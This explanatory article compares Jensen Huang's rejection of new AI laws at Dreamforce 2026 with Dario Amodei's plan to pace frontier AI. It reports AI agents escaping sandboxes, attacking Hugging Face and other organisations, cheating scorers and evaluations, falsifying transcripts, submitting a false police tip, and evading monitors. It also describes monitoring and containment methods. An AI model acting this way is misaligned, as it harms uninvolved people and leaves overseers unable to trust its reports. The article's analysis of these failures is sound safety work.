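# Jensen Huang's rejection of an AI slowdown at Dreamforce 2026

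## Amodei's call for a slowdown

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. On 15 September 2026, at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he told companies to "run as fast as you can" and said that the industry needed no new laws. Stanciuc reported in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026) that earlier in the same keynote, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, had argued for slowing AI down. Amodei had made his case three days before the keynote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

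CBS News introduced Huang as the head of the world's largest chipmaker in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we ..."*. Nvidia publishes some AI models, but its main business is selling hardware to the companies that build them. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, which launched in 2021 and makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, as he recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November sequel that proposes principles for AI legislation.

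Marc Benioff, who interviewed both men, is the chief executive of Salesforce, which runs Dreamforce and sells software that businesses use to keep track of their customers and sales. According to Albertson's *AI progress and responsibility* (2026), both guests had come to help launch products. Amodei was there for an extension of Salesforce's partnership with Anthropic, and Huang for Koa, a Salesforce model built on Nvidia's technology. Their policy dispute therefore took place at a sales event. ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) puts the keynote crowd at about 12,000, while Benioff spoke of 10,000 in the room and 10 million online.

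### What alarmed Amodei

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. Capability is how much an AI system can do. Alignment is the work of making the system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A model can become much more capable without becoming any better aligned, and Amodei's argument depends on this.

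Amodei had warned about AI for years before he called for a slowdown in September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Puel (2026), introducing a French translation in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

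Employees of frontier AI companies had made a similar call in July, when they signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei links to in his essay. On 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei's essay came at the end of a week in which, according to Puel, Anthropic employees had warned that AI's present course could end in human extinction.

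One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind is the speed of AI progress. He writes that since roughly the summer of 2026 AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems are getting better at building the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the development work, and each better model speeds up the research that leads to the next. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had written that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years before and now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. He now argues that the process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control what they build, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Around the same time he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential"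 growth of AI is a "warning sign"*, that this growth was a sign "that we need to slow down".

This first concern assumes that automating AI research will advance capability more than safety. AI can speed up both kinds of research, so faster progress is dangerous only if capability gains more. The assumption is plausible because a developer can quickly measure whether a new model writes better code, but may need months to find out whether it behaves well in situations nobody thought to test. Much of the disagreement about a slowdown depends on whether this assumption is correct.

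Amodei's other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

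Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to keep rising if AI grows more powerful without guardrails.

Amodei words this forecast as a worry about what a swarm could do and gives no probability. The damage would follow only if capabilities kept rising at about the current rate, alignment made no progress in the meantime, and some developer ran the swarm where it could get out. Counted from the date of the essay, the forecast covers March to September 2027, so the events of autumn 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it.

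Amodei also writes that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

### The three steps

The plan in Amodei's essay starts with action by a single company and ends with worldwide action. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

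The first step is for each frontier company to embed a team of outside evaluators, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei names METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge alignment. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, because a problem may arise in training long before there is a product to inspect. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

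In Amodei's second step, which he calls democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

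The third step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The difficulty is verification, since each side would need a way to know that the other had really slowed down.

Only the second and third steps could slow the industry. Placing an evaluator inside Anthropic does not delay training, but it means that other companies, and later other governments, could believe Anthropic if it said it was holding back. This is why Amodei calls it the key step for making any promise of pacing verifiable. Puel fairly describes the commitment as both modest and the first unilateral one by an AI laboratory.

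Anthropic did not slow down by itself because it thought a pause by one developer would achieve little. It had said earlier that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats that statement and doubts whether the proposed measures address the danger Amodei describes. This doubt has some merit because the forecast runs for 6 to 12 months, and agreements among competitors, let alone among governments, usually take longer.

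Dave Karpf, a writer who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, objects on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why, in that case, the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An outside assessor invited by a company can report a failure but cannot fine anybody. Amodei's request that governments make the arrangement compulsory partly addresses this, but a duty to admit evaluators is still weaker than a duty to act on their findings.

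### Pacing, halting and the pause of 2023

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He says this does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

Amodei's pacing proposal has no capability limit or end date, unlike the best-known earlier proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months.

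Amodei thinks the idea of pausing or slowing AI development "made little sense back then" because researchers would have had almost no misbehaviour to study. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in these ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if a slowdown bought even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

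Amodei's argument is good for alignment research but weaker for everything else. It implies that the best time to slow down is late, when models are capable enough to show dangerous behaviour but not yet capable enough to do great harm with it. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and his own forecast suggests it may be less than a year. He also argues that pacing would give society more time to deliberate about how to use AI, but that benefit never depended on how capable the models were. Legislatures and the public could have used extra time in 2023 too, so someone who signed the open letter for that reason has no reason to accept that it made little sense.

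### What Amodei said at Dreamforce

By the Tuesday of the keynote, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the essay. On stage, Benioff raised "the state of the AI industry and pacing". Stanciuc reports that Amodei answered with a hypothetical about a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record in the business and must decide what to do when another carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes.

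*AI發展太快？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports that Amodei described the responsible course as starting with one's own company rather than a competitor, by reviewing its safeguards, being more open about them and investing more in safety. The next step is to call on the rest of the industry to set higher standards together, and the last is to press for coordination between countries. "Let's look at our own record, right?" he said, as quoted by ABC7 San Francisco, adding that Anthropic might not have had a "big high profile incident" but that he was sure it was not perfect.

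Amodei did not name OpenAI, as the Chinese site Huxiu notes in *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), though few listeners can have missed the reference. The story follows the essay's order, from one company to the industry to the world, but is gentler. In the passage that Kelly quotes in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026), Amodei asks for better practices, transparency, more spending on safety and "standards for everyone", a request almost any company could applaud. He does not mention the plan's limit on the rate of progress, which would require companies to give something up. The choice of the car industry also suggests a role for governments, which set brake standards by law rather than leaving them to carmakers, and can order a recall.

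Benioff asked Amodei what had shocked him most. According to ABC7 San Francisco, Amodei said it was the pace of progress, "not just of the technology but of the economic side of it". He added that businesses had realised perhaps only 5 to 10 percent of the value the technology could give them even if it stopped improving that day.

According to Huxiu, the example given with the figure was Anthropic's head of business, who still tracks sales in Salesforce but no longer reads through its dashboards. He asks Claude for the week's ten largest deals and the ten the company is most likely to lose, then asks what the stalled deals have in common and how to rescue them. Models have been able to do this for some time, but few organisations have worked out how to build it into their routines. The 5 to 10 percent is therefore an estimate of how far businesses have put existing AI to use, not of how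 good the models are.

If Amodei's estimate is right, it answers the obvious objection to pacing, which is that it would stifle an industry in which investors have put enormous sums. If businesses have realised 10 percent of the available value, they could increase it tenfold with the models they already have. If they have realised 5 percent, they could increase it twentyfold. Commercial growth would then depend for years on companies learning to use AI, and developers could improve their models more slowly without holding back their customers.

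Neither Newtalk nor Huxiu reports how Amodei arrived at the number, and he offered it while promoting a product meant to help companies get more out of Claude. Any vendor in that position would tell customers they had barely begun to use its technology. Still, his broader point is believable even if the figure is a guess, since businesses have generally taken years to reorganise around a new technology.

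The harder problem is that the estimate describes the whole market, while each developer has to worry about its own share. A customer choosing between two models will often take the more capable one, however much unused value remains in both. A company that slowed down alone could lose its business to a rival even during a boom. Amodei seems to see this, since his claim that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage is about a *coordinated* strategy.

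## What Huang said at Dreamforce

Benioff interviewed Amodei and Huang one after the other, so neither had to answer the other's points. Amodei went first and Huang closed the keynote, according to Newtalk. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026), a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24, gives the same order. Huxiu acknowledges near the end of its article that Amodei, Huang and Altman, who also spoke at the conference, never appeared together, although it billed the day as a debate between the three on one stage.

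The keynote took place at the Moscone Center (Kelly, *‘It’s going to make software so much better’*, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco reported that more than 43,000 people had come to the city for the conference. About 12,000 of them attended the keynote. Benioff and Huang walked through the audience as they talked. When Huang steered him down an aisle, Benioff said, "Jensen, we're all following you, bro," Albertson reports.

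English-language reports quote parts of what Huang said. The fullest account is a Chinese-language report from Taiwan's Central News Agency, carried by Newtalk. Where it is the only source, Huang's exact English may differ from the wording here. Salesforce offers the whole keynote on demand.

### Before the question about safety

Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Nvidia-CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) goes through the conversation question by question in German. Its byline includes the outlet's AI bot, so it is more reliable for the order of topics than for the exact wording.

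Benioff began by asking where AI platforms were heading now that companies could adapt open models for themselves. Huang answered that the world was in a new industrial revolution, a line Moore (2026) used as the headline *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*. Huang said electricity had let people power almost everything and the internet had let them find everything. AI would be a new layer of infrastructure that let them know and do everything. He expected every company and every country to become an AI company.

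Benioff then asked how an ordinary business gets there. Huang described Nvidia's open models for language, proteins, robots and self-driving cars, and the software companies can use to run them as agents. He also described OpenShell, a secure sandbox that limits what an agent can reach. On open versus proprietary models, he thought the world would use closed models while each company also developed its own private ones.

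Huang had just presented a product for keeping agents contained, so he had a concrete example when he called safety an engineering problem. He had also been talking about companies in general, very few of which develop frontier models, so when he gave advice to "you" a few minutes later, he was addressing Salesforce's customers at least as much as Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The answer on pace and safety

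Benioff next asked Huang about the intense discussion in recent days of AI safety and the speed of AI development. Neither Netzwoche nor Newtalk reports Benioff naming Amodei in the question, and Newtalk does not report Huang naming him in the answer, so Huang appears to have been responding to the debate rather than to Amodei directly. Huang's position was already public. According to 정, he and President Trump had agreed the day before, in an impromptu phone call on stage at the All-In Summit, that they opposed AI regulation.

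Huang began by agreeing that safety was of the highest importance and in many ways the number one job, but he called it an engineering problem. He said the industry had to build its test environments safely and test its products.

Speaking of "all the companies here", Huang then said that if a company builds something and is "not confident in its functionality, capability or safety, then don't release it", according to ABC7 San Francisco's transcription. He called this "a very obvious thing to do". He was describing ordinary quality control, familiar to any software company, with safety as one of three grounds for holding a product back.

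Huang then advised companies to pace themselves until they were confident of releasing something the market would appreciate. He said the market mechanism already existed and each company only had to decide for itself. This led to the line that made the headlines, which Stanciuc quotes in English as "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." In context, he was arguing that new rules are unnecessary because companies already have an incentive to hold back an unsafe product, which customers would not value.

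Huang then said he thought a company could innovate fast and still make safe products. In Newtalk's account, he ended his answer by telling companies to run as fast as they could.

### The condition on running fast

Huang qualified his advice to run by saying that if a company ever felt it had lost control, or that its product might be unsafe, it should pause and make sure it had dealt with the problem properly.

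Newtalk reports both halves together. Elsewhere readers got different parts of the answer:

- ABC7 San Francisco quotes the release rule and mentions the rejection of new laws, but has neither the advice to run nor the condition.
- 정 likewise reports that companies should hold back products they have not found to be safe, and leaves out both the running and the pause.
- Darth Sahara (2026), in *«Нам не нужны новые законы»*, a Russian report that credits The Next Web, where Stanciuc's article appeared, has the advice to companies to pace themselves, again without the running or the pause.
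- The one-line summary of Stanciuc's article has "run as fast as you can" on its own.
- Abril (2026) has no condition in the headline *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*.

The last two cases are not very surprising, since a headline has little room for a condition. But Huang made his remarks about caution and speed within about a minute of each other, and the selection changes how he comes across. Someone who read only ABC7 San Francisco would have thought he was fairly cautious but disliked regulation, while someone who read only the headlines would have thought he wanted speed above all.

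Huxiu reports the advice to run, but applies it to the industry's technology as a whole. In its version, a company whose system goes out of control would stop alone while everyone else carries on. Huxiu also attributes several sharper lines to Huang, including one presented as a retort to Amodei, that do not appear in Newtalk's fuller and more sober report. Huxiu's version is poor evidence of what Huang said, though it is a fair guess at what his view implies.

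Huang used a similar phrase in a CBS News interview separate from the keynote, saying that AI should be developed "as fast as we can".

The condition also goes further than the release rule, which applies when a company is deciding whether to ship a product. A company can lose control of a model much earlier, during internal testing. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident happened during a test. If it counts as a loss of control, then Huang's advice was that OpenAI should pause and fix the problem. Newtalk does not report him applying the condition to that incident or any other, and it would be a stretch to say that he meant to. But his words can be read that way, which puts him closer to Amodei than the headlines suggest on what a single company should do after an accident.

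The weak point is the word "felt". It leaves the company to judge whether it has lost control, and a company that hasn't noticed the loss will not pause.

### Four separate claims

Huang ran several claims together in a short answer, and they need separate arguments:

1. Safety is an engineering problem, which companies can manage by building good test environments and testing their products.
2. A company should not release a product if it is not confident that the product is safe.
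3. Companies do not have to give up speed to get safety.
4. The industry needs no new laws or regulations, because the market already gives companies a reason to be careful and they can decide for themselves.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. Aircraft safety, for example, is largely an engineering problem, yet governments regulate it heavily. Amodei could endorse the release rule without contradicting his essay, since nobody in this dispute wants companies to ship products they believe are dangerous. He would also agree that much of alignment is technical work.

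Huang and Amodei disagree mainly about speed and law. Amodei thinks speed does reduce safety, at least at the frontier and for now. He also wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would require the kind of new law or regulation that Huang said nobody needs.

### Two meanings of "pace"

Huang and Amodei both talked about pacing, but they meant different things. Huang told a company to pace itself, while Amodei wants to pace the frontier, which no single company controls.

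| | Huang: "pace yourself" | Amodei: "pace the frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A company's doubt about its own product, or a feeling that it has lost control | Capabilities improving faster than safety work, with no particular accident required |
| Who decides | The company alone | Companies by agreement, with outside evaluators checking and governments helping or compelling |
| Whom it binds | Only the company that has the doubt | Frontier developers in democracies, then other countries' developers if possible |
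| Training or only release | Release for certain, and perhaps earlier work if the company loses control | The rate at which models improve, so training too, although training continues |

Huang's remedy can be stricter than Amodei's for the company concerned. Huang spoke of a pause, in which the company stops until it has solved its problem, whereas Amodei, according to 정, repeated on stage that pacing does not mean halting. But Huang's remedy applies to fewer companies, since a developer's competitors would continue if it paused on his advice.

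Huang's and Amodei's ideas differ most clearly when every company is confident. Suppose five developers have each tested their latest model and sincerely believe it is safe. None of them has any reason to slow down under Huang's advice, but under Amodei's they might still have to, because outside evaluators might not share their confidence, or because the next generation of models might arrive before anyone understands the present one. The choice between the two meanings therefore depends largely on how far a developer's confidence in its own model can be trusted.

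Benioff's position was between those of his guests, though closer to Huang's. After the keynote he told ABC7 San Francisco that this was "a very fluid moment" and that "we already have regulations around the models". Stanciuc reports that he later said the AI laboratories can set their own pace and must be held accountable. Huang had mentioned accountability only to the market. According to Darth Sahara, Benioff also compared AI to social media and did not want the damage social media had done to be repeated. Social media companies were mostly left to decide for themselves, so the comparison fits awkwardly with the view that AI companies can be too.

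### Jobs and software

Huang also rejected forecasts that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that it will shrink the software industry. 정 reports that Huang restated his view that both employment and the use of software will grow as AI spreads.

The forecast about software was more pressing for Huang's host, Marc Benioff, because Salesforce is one of the best-known companies in software as a service (SaaS), the business of renting out programs over the internet. Kelly recounts that people in the industry had been talking through 2026 about a "SaaSpocalypse". They feared that AI would do what customers now pay for such programs to do. Benioff dismissed the idea, as Moore (2026) reports in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the SaaSpocalypse is 'crazy nonsense'*. Huang agreed with him and said that AI was "going to make the software so much better".

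Huang's forecast is plausible if AI agents use programs in their work as people do, because more agents will then mean more use. Amodei's story about Anthropic's head of business illustrates how this could happen. Salesforce still holds the sales data, and Claude may well consult it more often than a busy executive would. But the software industry may not be healthier even if its products improve, because many companies charge by the number of people who use their product. If one person with an agent can do what ten people with ten accounts did before, revenue can fall even as use rises.

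The forecast about jobs has the same gap, since total employment can grow while particular occupations shrink. 정 reports no figures or time frame from Huang for either prediction. Both predictions were also convenient to make at a software company's conference.

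## Safety as an engineering problem

Huang did not set out his case against a slowdown step by step, but his remarks about testing and release fit together as an argument:

1. AI systems are products that companies build.
2. By testing a product, a company can find out whether it is safe.
3. A company that is not confident in its product can withhold it.
4. So if every company tests properly and withholds what it doubts, AI can be safe without a general slowdown.

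Few people would dispute the first step, though an AI model is an unusual product. Developers train it on data and rewards instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so engineers cannot look up what it will do in a given situation. They have to run it and observe, which makes testing especially important. The conclusion also depends on Huang's unstated assumption that an unsafe model does no serious harm until a company releases it.

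### A model that failed its tests

Within two weeks of the keynote, OpenAI provided a good example of Huang's point. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

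OpenAI set the standards itself. A safety test is of little use if no model ever fails it, and here OpenAI, a leading developer, withheld a model that failed one, so the release rule worked as Huang described. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model.

The case is weaker evidence for Huang's view that the market makes companies careful. OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Embarrassment over the attack may have influenced the decision as much as worry about what customers would buy.

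Anthropic's research also supports the engineering view, by tracing some misbehaviour to faults in how developers build models. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. Some tasks have loopholes, and a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real training environments with such loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

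If loopholes cause much of the trouble, engineers can look for and close them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for various defects, and reinstated those only after fixing them. This is ordinary quality control, and it is a strong example for Huang's argument that safety is an engineering problem. But Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and it does not believe that cheating in training explains every alignment failure.

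### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models. The agents were supposed to work separately on practice targets, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

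Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received impossible test tasks and were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most took part anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on their shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in and a few refused.

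The incident caused real but limited harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. At OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster, but the company's customers lost no data. The agents gained nothing from these intrusions, because many had found the correct answers days earlier and the scorer did not run the extra check they were trying to get around.

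OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype" that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI could therefore have fully followed the release rule and still had this incident. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not chosen to use a risky product.

The release rule may encourage companies to put their protection in the wrong place, because a company that thinks of safety mainly as a condition for release will spend most of its effort on what it is about to ship. OpenAI had given its public products safeguards that it left off these tests, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. It later found that, in the same kind of test, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software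 that ChatGPT's users get.

### Other harm during testing

Anthropic found four cases of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in each case the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a testing partner's set-up mistake had left it connected to the internet. One of the models was an internal research model, as at OpenAI, according to Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

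Anthropic considers these incidents narrow. Each involved a single copy of Claude that kept working on its assigned exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide what it had done. In some cases it tried to stop. The contrast with the hundreds of agents at OpenAI is fair, though this account comes from the company whose model was at fault.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

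In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, this time from internal use as well as evaluations. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions, including some on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact "minimal" and rates the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

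The police tip form is a good example of harm that is small but not trivial. Prokerala reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police marked the tip as spam, but a detective could have spent a day on it.

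Google had an accident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its Gemini model broke out of an outside tester's environment and hacked several companies, according to *Suspicious Minds*, a legal commentary for Lawfare (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026).

These cases show that a model can cause harm before it is released. None of them physically hurt anybody, so they do not show that harm before release is large. How much to worry about the next case depends on how much more capable the models become and whether developers learn to contain them.

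### Huang's reply: build the tests safely

Huang could have answered all this with his remark on stage, reported by Newtalk, that the industry must build its test environments safely. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published accounts of their incidents by then. He could fairly have said that they had run dangerous experiments in badly built test environments and needed to build better ones.

Much of the evidence supports Huang. OpenAI already had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm when the reasoning looks dangerous, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected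 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests, built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and then resumed testing. It also asked its testing partners to check beforehand that every task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. AISI paused its riskiest tests too. By the start of October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). All three organisations found specific faults and fixed many of them within a few months, without a new law or an agreement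 to slow the industry.

However, the reply creates a problem for Huang's argument. If test environments can be dangerous, a company has to be confident in a model before running it, not just before releasing it, and at that stage it knows much less about the model. Anthropic tells its partners to let the model try to escape first, under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is sensible, but the second sandbox may also have flaws, and a test environment that can contain this year's model may not contain next year's. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from, and they got out through weaknesses nobody there had known about.

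Containment also does not change how the model behaves. Anthropic says its incidents were only partly operational failures and also involved two alignment failures, which were motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. When Anthropic researchers edited one record to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking. A better sandbox would have kept the incidents from reaching other people's computers, but it would not have made the model more trustworthy outside the sandbox, where customers use it.

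At OpenAI and Anthropic, treating safety as an engineering problem also meant slowing down, at least for a while. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

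### What a company can learn from a test

The second step of Huang's argument is that a company can test whether its product is safe. Engineers know roughly what loads a brake or a bridge will face, and the steel behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested.

One problem is that models cheat on tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have solved the problem, so its score no longer measures what the tester wanted to measure. Test records can also mislead. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested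 that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the same falsifications could mislead a human investigator who reads the transcripts.

Because tests leave so much uncertain, developers also monitor models while they work. Often a second AI model reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can catch the agent doing something wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, concluded that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

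AISI tested how much a model can work out without writing anything down by setting mathematics problems and allowing no visible working. According to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems any earlier model had solved would take such a student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot check reasoning that the model never writes down.

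AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15 percent for models tested earlier and 32 percent for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by a code name.

The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Claude refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Ifeng reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

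Huang could reply that he asked companies for confidence, not proof, because no branch of engineering offers certainty. That is reasonable, but airlines' confidence in aircraft that might fail rests on decades of records from which engineers can estimate how often they do. AI developers replace their best models every few months, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". A developer can therefore be sincerely confident because of tests whose error rate is unknown.

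So testing supports only part of the second step. A test can show that a model is unsafe, which was all OpenAI needed to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model may pass because it is safe or because the test missed something, so the release rule can do little about unsafe models that pass.

### How long companies took to notice

Huang advises a company to pause once it feels it has lost control, but in 2026 companies were often slow to notice that they had. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July. An internal team at OpenAI had seen some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not know how important that activity was.

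Anthropic began searching its own records in July because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, that came to light only in August. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The false police tip went undetected and unreported for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). O'Keefe and Winter mention that OpenAI's agents also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and that outside researchers discovered the attack months later.

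None of this suggests that the companies hid anything, and Anthropic's larger search went well beyond what anyone required. But with delays this long, a company may pause only after the damage is done. Better monitoring would shorten the delays, which is another reason to worry about AISI's findings.

### Models too risky to release

By late November, the release rule faced a harder case. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Although these employees disagreed and their fears are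 not measurements, they are closer to the models than almost anyone else.

Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The release rule would allow this, because it only bars a company from releasing a model it is not confident in. The company could still use that model to write its own code and run its own research.

Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The summer's incidents support the second point. An internal model can still reach the internet if its sandbox fails, and it runs alongside the systems a developer most needs to protect, including those used to train the next model.

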